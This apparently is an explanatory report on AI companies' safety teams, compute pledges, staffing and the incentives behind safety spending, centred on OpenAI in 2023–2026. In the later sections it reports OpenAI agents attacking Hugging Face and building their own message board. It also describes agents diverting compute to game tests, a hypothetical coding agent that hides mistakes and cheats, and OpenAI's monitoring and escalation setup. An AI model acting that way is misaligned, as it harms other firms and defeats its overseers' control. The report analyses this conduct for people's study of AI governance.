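OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025 and in February 2026 gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and planned to make changes across the company with him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro held the post for about six months. None of the three heads of Preparedness from 2023 to 2026 stayed in the post for a full year, and about ten months passed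 between Candela's departure and Scandinaro's arrival.

These changes alone don't amount to disbanding, because a team can survive a series of short-lived leaders if its staff stay and its tests keep running. But they made the team's position in August 2026 harder to judge, because it had already gone through a period when its work was spread around and it had no leader.

### The dispute of August 2026

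The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, which summarises the report, adds that no dedicated central unit remained. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves.

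OpenAI described the change as part of streamlining. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman as saying that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". OpenAI had explained the end of Superalignment in much the same way two years earlier.

In its denial to several outlets, OpenAI said that cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement had their own research leaders under Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget changed its story, apologised, and wrote that it understood the only change to the team to be Scandinaro's exit as head. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but left its original article up below the denial. It pointed out that nobody disputed how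 work was divided among senior staff, and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

The two sides give these answers to the five questions:

| Question | Financial Times, as other outlets relay it | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Own leader? | No. Scandinaro has moved to other work | Subject leads, who report to the head of safety |
| Staff still together? | No. Existing teams have taken over the work | Yes. The team still exists |
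| Own budget? | No information | No information |
| Agenda still pursued? | Yes, divided by subject | Yes |
| One person who sees the whole risk? | No central unit does | Jain, by implication |

The evidence supports the Financial Times on the first question. OpenAI's statement named no new head of preparedness, and Engadget accepted in its correction that the old one had gone. Jain's main job is safety, but she runs all of Safety Systems, which also includes teams with other tasks. OpenAI's job advert *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, online in September, describes one of them, an Agent Safety team that trains AI agents to avoid severe mistakes. If running Safety Systems makes Jain the leader of Preparedness, it also makes her the leader of every other safety group beneath her, and the question can no longer be used to distinguish between them.

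The answer to the fifth question depends on how closely somebody has to look. Jain receives reports from all three subject leads, so she could in principle notice that two moderate findings add up to a serious one. This would have been the main part of a head of preparedness's job, but Jain has to fit it in with her other work. The three subjects match the three categories of risk that OpenAI tracks most closely under its 2025 framework. The framework lists further risks for study, such as nuclear and radiological weapons and models that deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI named no lead for these in its statement, though other safety staff may well cover some of them. A head responsible for the whole subject would at least have to decide who covers them.

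If the biology and cyber specialists still plan their work together and think of themselves as one group, OpenAI has kept the Preparedness team and removed a layer of management. If each specialist now works on the plans of a different team, the Financial Times is right that the team was disbanded. TNW saw no sign that anyone had lost a job, but a company can disband a team without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's statement did not say how many people were in Preparedness or whether they still worked together.

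OpenAI's job adverts give its denial some support. The advert for *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* was online on 10 August, after the reported closure but about a week before the story spread, and it described the Preparedness team as dedicated to addressing critical risks. The Financial Times had not yet published its story, so OpenAI was not keeping the advert up in response. The advert gave the team three jobs: measuring what models can do, keeping safeguards on track, and coordinating the work by setting targets for other staff. The third is close to the overview that critics said OpenAI had lost. In June, the advert for *Data Scientist, Preparedness* had also given the team overall coordination of preparing for AGI.

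Adverts can go out of date. A recruiter may reuse a team's description for months after the team has changed, and a company that has just denied closing a team has an obvious reason to keep the team's name. But someone has edited at least one of these descriptions. OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, online in October, omits the usual references to misuse and security from the team's description, and the cut left a broken sentence. The advert says that Preparedness is hiring for work on self-improving AI, the subject that Scandinaro reportedly moved to. He may be building a group under the old name, though the advert doesn't mention him.

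The word "disbanded" is also awkward because OpenAI said in 2025 that preparedness work was distributed across multiple teams, which is close to what the Financial Times described 16 months later. If the second arrangement counts as a disbanding, the first probably does too, and in that case OpenAI revived the team when it hired Scandinaro. A more cautious description is that Preparedness lost its own head in July 2026 and continues in name as a set of subject groups under the head of safety. Only people inside OpenAI can say whether those groups still form one team.

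### Madry's return

Madry left OpenAI in May 2026, saying he wanted to work on how AI could change the economy. On 19 October he announced that he was returning and that his departure had turned out to be more of a sabbatical. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reports that he returned because he thought AI progress had entered a different regime, in which safety challenges had to become a central priority. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he had asked Madry to work with him on the pace of progress, its implications, and how these should shape OpenAI's strategy.

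Neither Madry nor Pachocki stated what formal post Madry would hold, Infobae notes. Several headlines called him the former head of safety or of preparedness, which could suggest that he was taking his old job back. Advising the chief scientist on strategy is a different job from running a team that tests models for biological and cyber risk. It might give him a wider view of the danger than a head of preparedness has, since the pace of training affects every category of risk. But he would be outside the group that measures the risk, and would have no staff of testers unless OpenAI gave him one.

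OpenAI also kept using the old name after his return. On 20 November, a month after his announcement, it was still advertising for a *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* on "the Preparedness team", and the advert still listed coordination among the team's jobs.

### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

Two older cases outside OpenAI are useful because some of what happened afterwards is known. The teams involved worked more on fairness and ordinary product harms than on catastrophic risk.

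Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers and engineers foresee how their AI features could hurt people. It had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023, as Platformer reported at the time. Most of the team had therefore gone before its end became public. It still had a leader at the time of the layoffs, so only its staff numbers would have shown how little was left.

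Microsoft replied that it was still investing in responsible AI. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. By its own count, the number of people working on responsible AI grew after the team closed, from nearly 350 in May 2023, about a third of them full-time, to more than 400 a year later, over half of them full-time. But former members of the team had told Platformer that their job was to show product teams how to apply the rules, which the product teams often couldn't work out for themselves. A larger rule-writing office doesn't necessarily do that job, and a company-wide headcount doesn't show whether anyone does.

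Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the group that builds generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said the move would bring them closer to the development of its main products and that they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. This counts as a disbanding because the staff no longer shared a leader or programme, even though they stayed at Meta and nobody had to stop working on responsible AI.

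Some evidence that the work continued came the next month, when Meta released a set of safety tools for generative AI, including a filter that other developers could use to screen users' prompts and a model's replies. In February 2025 it published a framework for severe risks from its most advanced models. Both fit the agenda of the group that took in most of the staff. But the old team had also worked on fairness in Meta's existing products, and the filter didn't continue that work. Specialists who join a product group tend to take up that group's problems, and their old work that doesn't fit can end without anyone deciding to end it.

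### What a name tells an outsider

The number of safety teams a company has closed is a poor measure of how much safety work it has stopped. Adnkronos calls Preparedness the third OpenAI safety team to disappear in two years, but it also lists three earlier closures (Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment), which would make Preparedness the fourth. Even a correct total would give a seven-person group that explained the company's mission the same weight as a team that tested whether models could help with biological weapons.

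The work itself is better evidence. Infobae reports that in September 2026, about a month after the argument over Preparedness, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattack, the first time it had given a model that rating. Someone had run the tests, compared the results with the framework and reported an unwelcome answer. Whether or not the team existed that month, someone was still doing the core of the work Madry set it up to do. One rating doesn't show that the biology tests were equally thorough, or that anyone had looked for dangers that span more than one subject.

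A named team is still useful to outsiders because they can see when a post on it is empty. When Preparedness had no head in 2025, OpenAI eventually had to advertise the job, and the press could report the vacancy and ask who was doing the work. OpenAI left no such post when it moved the seven members of Mission Alignment to teams it did not name. If all seven resigned, OpenAI would have no vacancy on a mission alignment team to fill, and its careers page would show no change.

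## Promises of compute and staff

A company can promise its safety researchers resources, such as a share of its compute or a number of staff positions, without promising to keep any particular team. Outsiders can check the promise only if the company states the amount, the total it is a share of, the period it covers, what counts as safety work, and who will verify the result.

Suppose Alder AI, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, promises "10 per cent of our compute for safety". The base could be the chips Alder owns today, everything it will rent next year, or only what its research department uses. Since Alder set no time period, it can always answer that the 10 per cent is still to come. It can also count the training that makes its chatbot more polite as safety work. If nobody outside the company sees the records, Alder can wait until someone asks and then pick the most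 convenient answers.

A checkable promise would need more detail. Alder might say that alignment research will get at least 5 per cent of the chip-hours the company uses in every quarter from 2027 to 2030 (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), that training for products doesn't count towards that share, and that an outside auditor will publish the percentage. This is half the original number, but outsiders could tell if Alder broke the promise.

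### The wording of OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it founded the Superalignment team, which it closed ten months later. The company wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

OpenAI gave a quantity and a four-year period, but did not say how much compute it had secured. "Secured" could mean only chips already running, or it could include capacity under contract that would not arrive for years. OpenAI set no schedule within the four years, so it could leave most of the compute to the last one. It did not name anyone to verify delivery.

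The post was also unclear about who would get the compute. OpenAI first wrote that it was starting a new team and dedicating the 20 per cent "to this effort", which sounds like a promise to the team. Further down, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected "many teams to contribute". That could mean OpenAI had promised the compute to research on the subject, and that several teams would share it.

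Many people missed the words "to date" in OpenAI's pledge. The South China Morning Post described it as 20 per cent of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to mean a fifth of everything the company would have until 2027. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

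### How much a fifth could be

The size of the pledge depends heavily on how fast a company grows. In an invented example, let C be one year's use of the compute that the company held when it made the pledge. If its use triples every year, it uses C in the first year, 3C in the second, 9C in the third and 27C in the fourth, for a total of 40C.

If the company gives safety a total of 20 per cent of C, spread equally over four years, safety gets 0.05C a year and 0.2C in all, which is 0.5 per cent of the compute the company uses over that time. If the company instead reserves a fifth of its original capacity every year, safety gets 0.2C a year and 0.8C in all, or 2 per cent. If it gives safety a fifth of the compute it actually uses each year, safety gets 8C in all.

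| Year | Company's use | Safety's share: 20% of C over four years | Safety's share: 20% of original capacity every year | Safety's share: 20% of each year's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 3C | 1.7% | 6.7% | 20% |
| 3 | 9C | 0.6% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 4 | 27C | 0.2% | 0.7% | 20% |
| All four | 40C | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |

Safety researchers would get 40 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous one. The amount also depends on what "secured" means. If the company already had contracts for everything it would use in the first three years, the base would be 13C, and a fifth of that is 2.6C, or 6.5 per cent of the total.

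The company could also deliver the whole 0.2C at the end. In the fourth year, this would take less than three days of its computing. Waiting could help because later models are more like the superintelligence the researchers worry about, and they may learn more from experiments on those models. But a team with a four-year deadline needs early results to decide what to try next, and it can't get them if most of its compute arrives in the final months.

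Safety research can gain compute even as its share of the company's total falls. If the total grew from C in the first year to 27C in the fourth, while safety's share fell from 20 to 5 per cent, safety's compute would grow from 0.2C to 1.35C, almost sevenfold. The amount of compute determines which experiments researchers can run, but experiments on the newest models need more compute as the models grow. A team whose compute grows much more slowly than the company's may therefore no longer be able to study the models that matter most.

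### What Superalignment received

Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune that the team never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but the sources said leadership routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn, and OpenAI did not comment.

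These sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Two former members of the team made similar complaints under their own names. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". William Saunders (2024) told a US Senate hearing that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

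This is good evidence that the team was short of compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the promise as written. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20 per cent a year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. If it meant 5 per cent a year, a team with 5 per cent of the July 2023 compute would have been on schedule, though far below 20 per cent. The sources gave no exact share, so readers can't tell whether the team had more or less than 5 per cent. OpenAI closed the team long before the fourth year, when it may have meant to deliver most of the compute.

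That defence would not have helped the researchers much, because they had a four-year programme to plan. Leadership could have ended the uncertainty by giving them a schedule. According to the sources, the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive days later. Another said compute had been short from the start. The sources told Kahn that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about its compute. If so, a public four-year pledge depended in practice on one executive's standing with his colleagues.

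### OpenAI's reply

In the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (July 2024), five US senators asked what steps OpenAI was taking to honour its pledge to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to AI safety research or, if it didn't plan to honour it, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered by letter that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). He added that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one team.

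Altman made the same point in public the next day. In a post reproduced by NDTV, he promised that at least a fifth of OpenAI's computing resources would go to safety work "across the entire company". Neither his post nor Kwon's answer about the pledge gave the share that safety had received so far, though the senators had asked for a percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to keep its promise.

OpenAI has a reasonable case about the team, since it wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. It had also made this argument before the senators wrote. In a safety update in May, on the day Fortune published its investigation, OpenAI (2024) said that its safety work "has always happened across OpenAI".

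The company's case is much weaker on what counts as safety work. In 2023 it promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, and the post described work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models like ChatGPT as separate from the new team's work. A filter that stops ChatGPT from writing malware would count towards the pledge as Altman described it in 2024, but not towards the original. OpenAI needs such filters to sell its products, so it could meet much of the broader pledge with work it would have done anyway.

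OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams came up again in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that she left in late 2024 after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that OpenAI needed computing power to develop commercial products, the Piedmont Exedra reported. That need explains why safety researchers had to compete for chips, though it does not show how many they got. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its compute pledge, because Musk had accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying the company's founding vision for money.

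### Counting the staff

Headcounts raise the same questions as shares of compute, though they look simpler. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that August that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had been working on AGI safety there were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

Kokotajlo counted people on any team who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI. He left out those who worked on the safety of existing products, and Goldman noted that OpenAI certainly had such people. Kokotajlo was also describing what had happened to an existing group, so the fall from 30 to 16 would not reflect any new researchers OpenAI might have hired for the same work that summer.

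His numbers were round, and he had left OpenAI four months earlier, though he still had friends doing this work there. With so few people, an error of three in each number could put the loss anywhere from 30 to 61 per cent. But Goldman named ten researchers who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and John Schulman, and these would account for most of a fall of 14. In the statement she quoted, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record but gave no count of its own.

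Figures for other companies are hard to compare with Kokotajlo's because they cover different kinds of work. Listing Microsoft's 400 responsible AI staff, the 90 people Google moved out of DeepMind and OpenAI's 16 side by side would suggest that Microsoft had 25 times as many safety staff as OpenAI. Olson pictured the whole field on one transatlantic flight, but Microsoft's staff alone could fill a large aeroplane, so Olson was presumably using a much narrower definition than Microsoft's.

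### How relabelling changes the figures

A company can change any of these figures by changing what it counts as safety, without changing anyone's work. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips. It uses 10 for alignment experiments, 40 for testing whether its models could enable severe harm, and 150 for training its chatbot on human feedback, which makes the chatbot both safer and more useful. The company can say that safety gets 1 per cent of its compute if it counts only the experiments, 5 per cent if it adds the tests, or 20 per cent if it also adds the training.

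It also matters whether a promised share is measured in chips or in computing power. A company that gives its safety researchers the oldest fifth of its chips gives them much less than a fifth of its computing power if the newer chips are several times faster.

Relabelling can distort headcounts, as OpenAI's Superalignment team shows. A chart of the team's size would start at zero in July 2023, reach about 25, and drop back to zero in May 2024. The rise would overstate the growth in safety staff, because most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined Superalignment, as Leike said in remarks reported by AIwire. The drop would also be exaggerated, because some of those who stayed at OpenAI moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, as Kokotajlo told Goldman. The chart would still hide a real loss, because it would not distinguish researchers who resigned from those who changed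 teams.

Companies have even more choice in how they calculate safety spending. Alder could count only its testers' salaries, or it could add those of the security staff who guard its models and the lawyers who write its safety framework. It could also value its safety team's chips at what they cost to run or at the higher price that customers would pay for them. Switching to the customer price would increase its reported safety spending even if the team received no more chips.

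Relabelling can be honest. A company that moves safety researchers into product teams may report a smaller central team while doing as much safety work as before. The best protection for readers is for the company to publish a definition of safety work and keep it for several years. Even if the definition is generous, readers can then see whether resources are growing.

### What companies disclose

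The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest regular comparison of AI companies' safety practices, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the July 2026 edition, it graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, but none of the other six companies got more than a D+.

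The other domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability. None of the six is devoted to safety staff or spending, and the scorecard gives no headcounts or budgets. Readers therefore can't learn from Anthropic's B+ for information sharing how many safety researchers it employs or how much compute they get. A company could improve its grade by publishing more about its tests, even if it cut the compute for running them that same year.

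The index is more useful for tracking other kinds of commitment. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the winter 2025 edition to C. Neither finding shows whether OpenAI was giving safety research more or less compute than before.

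California's disclosure law does not fill this gap either. Companies have a good commercial reason to keep some of these figures private, because a rival could use their total compute to estimate the size of their next model. But an outside auditor could check the records and publish only the percentage that goes to safety and the definition of safety used. Anthropic has already given METR access to such records for a different purpose, and OpenAI could let an auditor check its four-year pledge from 2023, which ends in July 2027.

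## Why companies fund safety research and why they cut it

A company that does safety research pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. It gets most of the benefit when the research stops a chatbot from insulting customers, because those customers stay. But if the research stops a model from helping a criminal break into a hospital's computers, most of the benefit goes to the hospital and its patients, who may never have used the model. Companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

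Competitors get some of the benefit from safety research too. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI companies do too little of it, partly because it has high upfront costs and the results spill over to others. If Alder AI, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, spent a year finding out why its coding agent hides mistakes and then published the answer, its competitors could fix their own agents for almost nothing. If Alder kept the answer secret, everyone else's agents would go on hiding mistakes.

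### A small model of the decision

Economists would describe Alder's problem as a choice about how to divide its compute. Let x be the share that goes to safety, which leaves 1 − x for making models more capable. Alder chooses x to maximise ln(capability) + s·ln(safety), or

ln(1 − x) + s·ln(x)

Here s is the share of the safety benefit that Alder captures, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The natural logarithm, ln, gives diminishing returns, since going from 10 chips to 20 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

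Alder should keep moving compute to safety until the gain in safety from moving a little more would equal the loss in capability. The gain is s/x and the loss is 1/(1 − x). Setting them equal gives x = s/(1 + s).

| Share of the benefit captured (s) | Compute for safety | Compute for safety if capability counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 5% |

If Alder has 1,000 chips and captures a tenth of the benefit, it gives about 91 of them to safety, compared with 500 if it captured the whole benefit. The 50 per cent share follows from the assumption that safety and capability matter equally, so it is not an estimate of what real companies should spend. The model is more useful for showing how steeply safety's share falls as s, the fraction of the benefit Alder captures, falls. When s is small, safety's share is close to s, so doubling s from 0.1 to 0.2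 nearly doubles safety's share of compute, from 9 to 17 per cent.

In this model, a company's size does not affect its safety share. If a real company's safety share shrinks as it grows, the explanation under the model is that either the company captures less of the benefit than before or capability has become more valuable to it.

Competition can make capability more valuable, as the last column shows. When a rival is about to launch, a better model this month may be worth twice as much to Alder as in a quiet market. Alder then cuts safety from 9 to 5 per cent, even though nobody there cares any less about safety. Anthropic faced a similar problem with its promise to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. It rolled back the promise in February 2026, defending the decision with an argument about what would happen if one developer paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI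 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The model treats safety and capability as separate, but research on human feedback improves both, and a company would pay for it even if s were zero. The model also uses one value of s for every kind of harm, though a company captures far more of the benefit of preventing rude replies than of preventing a bioweapon. Finally, it treats the company as a single person with a single aim. In a real company, executives who disagree about safety bargain over the budget, and some would spend more on safety research than profit justifies.

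### Two fuller models

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a developer that sells access to its model to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, not the developer's. The developer still has a reason to make the model safer, because the agencies will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble, but how much more depends on bargaining. Suppose extra safety training would cost the developer $6 million and save the agencies $10 million. If bargaining gives the developer half of the saving, it would get back only $5 million, so it does not do the training, even though the industry as a whole would have gained $4 million.

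Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. Competition can therefore increase spending on preventing faults that cost a business money, even though the race to launch can reduce spending on precautions that delay a release. The analysis covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce and excludes catastrophic risks.

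*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, presents a model in which AI agents can divert some of a firm's computing capacity to an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a loss that hits every firm. One firm's agents barely change the chance of that loss, so each investor treats it as fixed, and all of them may buy too much AI capacity as a result. Pinter cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example of one firm's agents imposing costs on another firm.

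Firms in the model can also pay for verification, checks that make agents less inclined to divert capacity. More verification does not always leave people better off, because when every firm verifies more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and agents again have more reason to divert capacity. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can still raise welfare, though in a version with two industries the market can invest too little in AI capacity. Pinter supports the claim that firms ignore shared risk, but does not give a figure for how much they should spend on safety. The paper's central estimate that agents currently divert little capacity relies on parameter values that language models suggested, which is weak evidence.

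### Rewarding what a company can measure

A company may want safety work and still discourage it through the way it pays people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. A worker's attention is limited, so if the employer pays more for the measurable tasks, the worker gives less attention to the others. The paper's example is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. When an important task is hard to measure, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus.

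An engineer at Alder might be responsible both for a coding agent's score on a programming test and for noticing when the agent cheats. She gets a new score every night, but nobody can count the cheating she missed. If her bonus depends on the score, she will spend more of her time raising the score. An agent that cheats well may also score higher, so finding the cheating could reduce her bonus.

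Alder could drop the bonus or divide the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, even if the two workers are equally good at everything. It should then give strong incentives only to the worker with the measurable tasks. Unlike the argument about independence, this argument for dedicated safety staff allows them to sit among the model's developers, as long as their pay and promotion don't depend on the launch.

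OpenAI's July 2026 merger put research and safety under one executive, a combination that is risky according to the theory. How much this matters depends on how her superiors judge her, which outsiders don't know. The theory also assumes that an employer can separate the tasks, but choosing what to reward during training affects both a model's ability and its honesty, so a company can't always give the two to different people.

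Researchers may favour measurable problems within safety as well. *Whose Safety?* found that 93.8 per cent of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 relied on automated metrics, while about 1 per cent studied people. Only 28 papers covered control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk. But company incentives can't be the whole reason, because the sample includes university researchers, who have no product to launch and may choose problems with a clear score because such work is easier to publish.

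### What companies chose to study

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues tried to predict which safety research topics companies would neglect. Human feedback and interpretability accounted for 50 of the 80 papers they reviewed, and robustness and safety evaluations for another 19. The other seven of their 11 categories accounted for the remaining 11 papers.

For each category, they asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback does well on all three counts. They expected companies to go on neglecting three areas:

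- Model organisms are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately build to show a dangerous trait, such as deception. They attract alarming publicity and may encourage new regulation. If something later goes wrong, they may also help to prove that the company knew of the danger.
- Multi-agent safety concerns harm from AI systems interacting with one another. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to say who is to blame, so each company has less to fear.
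- Safety by design means looking for kinds of AI that are safer from the start. It could take many years, and success might mean abandoning the technology that companies currently sell.

The study predicted that companies would do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. Its papers end in July 2024, so later events allow a rough check. The prediction about control looks good. By August 2026, OpenAI was running detectors on the internal activity of its most capable models during training and tests with tools. Multi-agent safety became urgent sooner than the incentives suggested. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had built their own message board. They all belonged to OpenAI, so it was clear which company was responsible.

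Delaney and colleagues did not consider the values of founders and staff, partly because companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes grow. But their data suggest that values matter. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and its researchers pioneered work on model organisms, which the study found companies have little commercial reason to pursue.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. Unlike the smaller 2024 study, it included Meta, Microsoft and research on products already in use. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. Only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance.

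Strauss and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for this gap. A company that documents harm from its own product may scare off customers and attract regulators. This is plausible, but the universities have no such product to protect and did only slightly better, at 6 per cent. They may have struggled because they can't see the companies' records of how people use the products. The counts also don't show that companies care less about safety in general. By the study's broad definition, safety research accounted for about 18 per cent of the companies' papers on generative AI and 13 per cent of the universities'.

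### Customers, recruits, courts and insurers

Anything that makes a company bear more of the harm it causes, or rewards it for preventing harm, raises s. Customers do this for faults that affect them. A bank that might use Alder's chatbot will ask how often it invents account balances, and will buy from someone else if the answer is bad. The bank has much less reason to ask whether the same model could help someone make a toxin. Market pressure is therefore strongest for accidents that hurt a company's own customers, and Trout finds that it is weakest for catastrophes that hurt other people.

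Delaney and colleagues point out that a good safety reputation helps a company attract talented staff. Recruits may care about preventing AI catastrophes, and specialists can recognise impressive interpretability work that customers would never notice. A researcher with several offers can choose the company that takes her subject seriously. Companies therefore have a reason to fund work that no customer would pay for, but also to favour work that impresses other researchers, which is not always the work that prevents the most harm.

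Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, should make a company care about outsiders. But a company can't pay more than it has. If Alder has $50 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of harm, the expected harm is $5 billion. Alder can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion. Even with perfect courts, s for this risk is only 0.1. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Alder would bear the full cost of a $5 billion accident, so liability is weakest for the largest disasters.

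Liability can also discourage research. If Alder's scientists show that its model sometimes deceives users, a court may later treat the result as proof that Alder knew about the deception. Executives who fear this might prefer not to run the experiment. A law could reduce this incentive by also treating a failure to test as negligence.

Insurance could correct some of these weaknesses. An insurer that covered Alder's largest risks would charge an annual premium, which Alder could lower by becoming safer. The insurer could also inspect Alder's work, refuse cover until it fixed a problem, or pay for safety research itself. One drawback is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Trout concludes that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect, and notes that insurers have often failed. To win customers, some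 have set premiums too low, and some have encouraged clients to complete checklists rather than reduce their risks.

Alder would also have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily, because its premiums would pay for harm beyond $50 billion that the victims would otherwise bear. Trout therefore proposes that governments require narrow insurance against catastrophes, ideally from one specialised insurer that the leading developers own together. That insurer would lose money after an accident at any of them, so it would have a reason to fund research that they could all use. Premiums would be hard to set because this kind of disaster has never happened. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the paper.

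Regulation can raise s through fines, or make it less important by setting a minimum safety level that every company must meet. In Tsoy's model, such minimums increase investment in safety, whether they apply to the developer or to its business customers. Very strict ones reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market. Rules that require tests also affect which tests companies develop. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may design evaluations that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass.

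### What followed the Hugging Face attack

A visible incident can push companies to fund safety research faster than liability and regulation do. The July 2026 incident harmed another company, but everyone could trace the harm to OpenAI. Axios quoted an unnamed source who said the incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about scaling up safely.

OpenAI described its response in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It reports that the company first stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Engineers then decided case by case which work could resume. The two-week training pause and the hold on OpenAI's largest run were in addition to these restrictions. The company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost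 and delays to frontier research".

The company also expanded its monitoring. Automated detectors flag suspicious activity and pass it to more powerful systems that investigate. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity it covers. At that rate, Alder would need about 200 extra chips to monitor activity that uses 1,000 chips. The 20 per cent figure is not a share of OpenAI's total compute and is unrelated to the company's 2023 pledge of 20 per cent.

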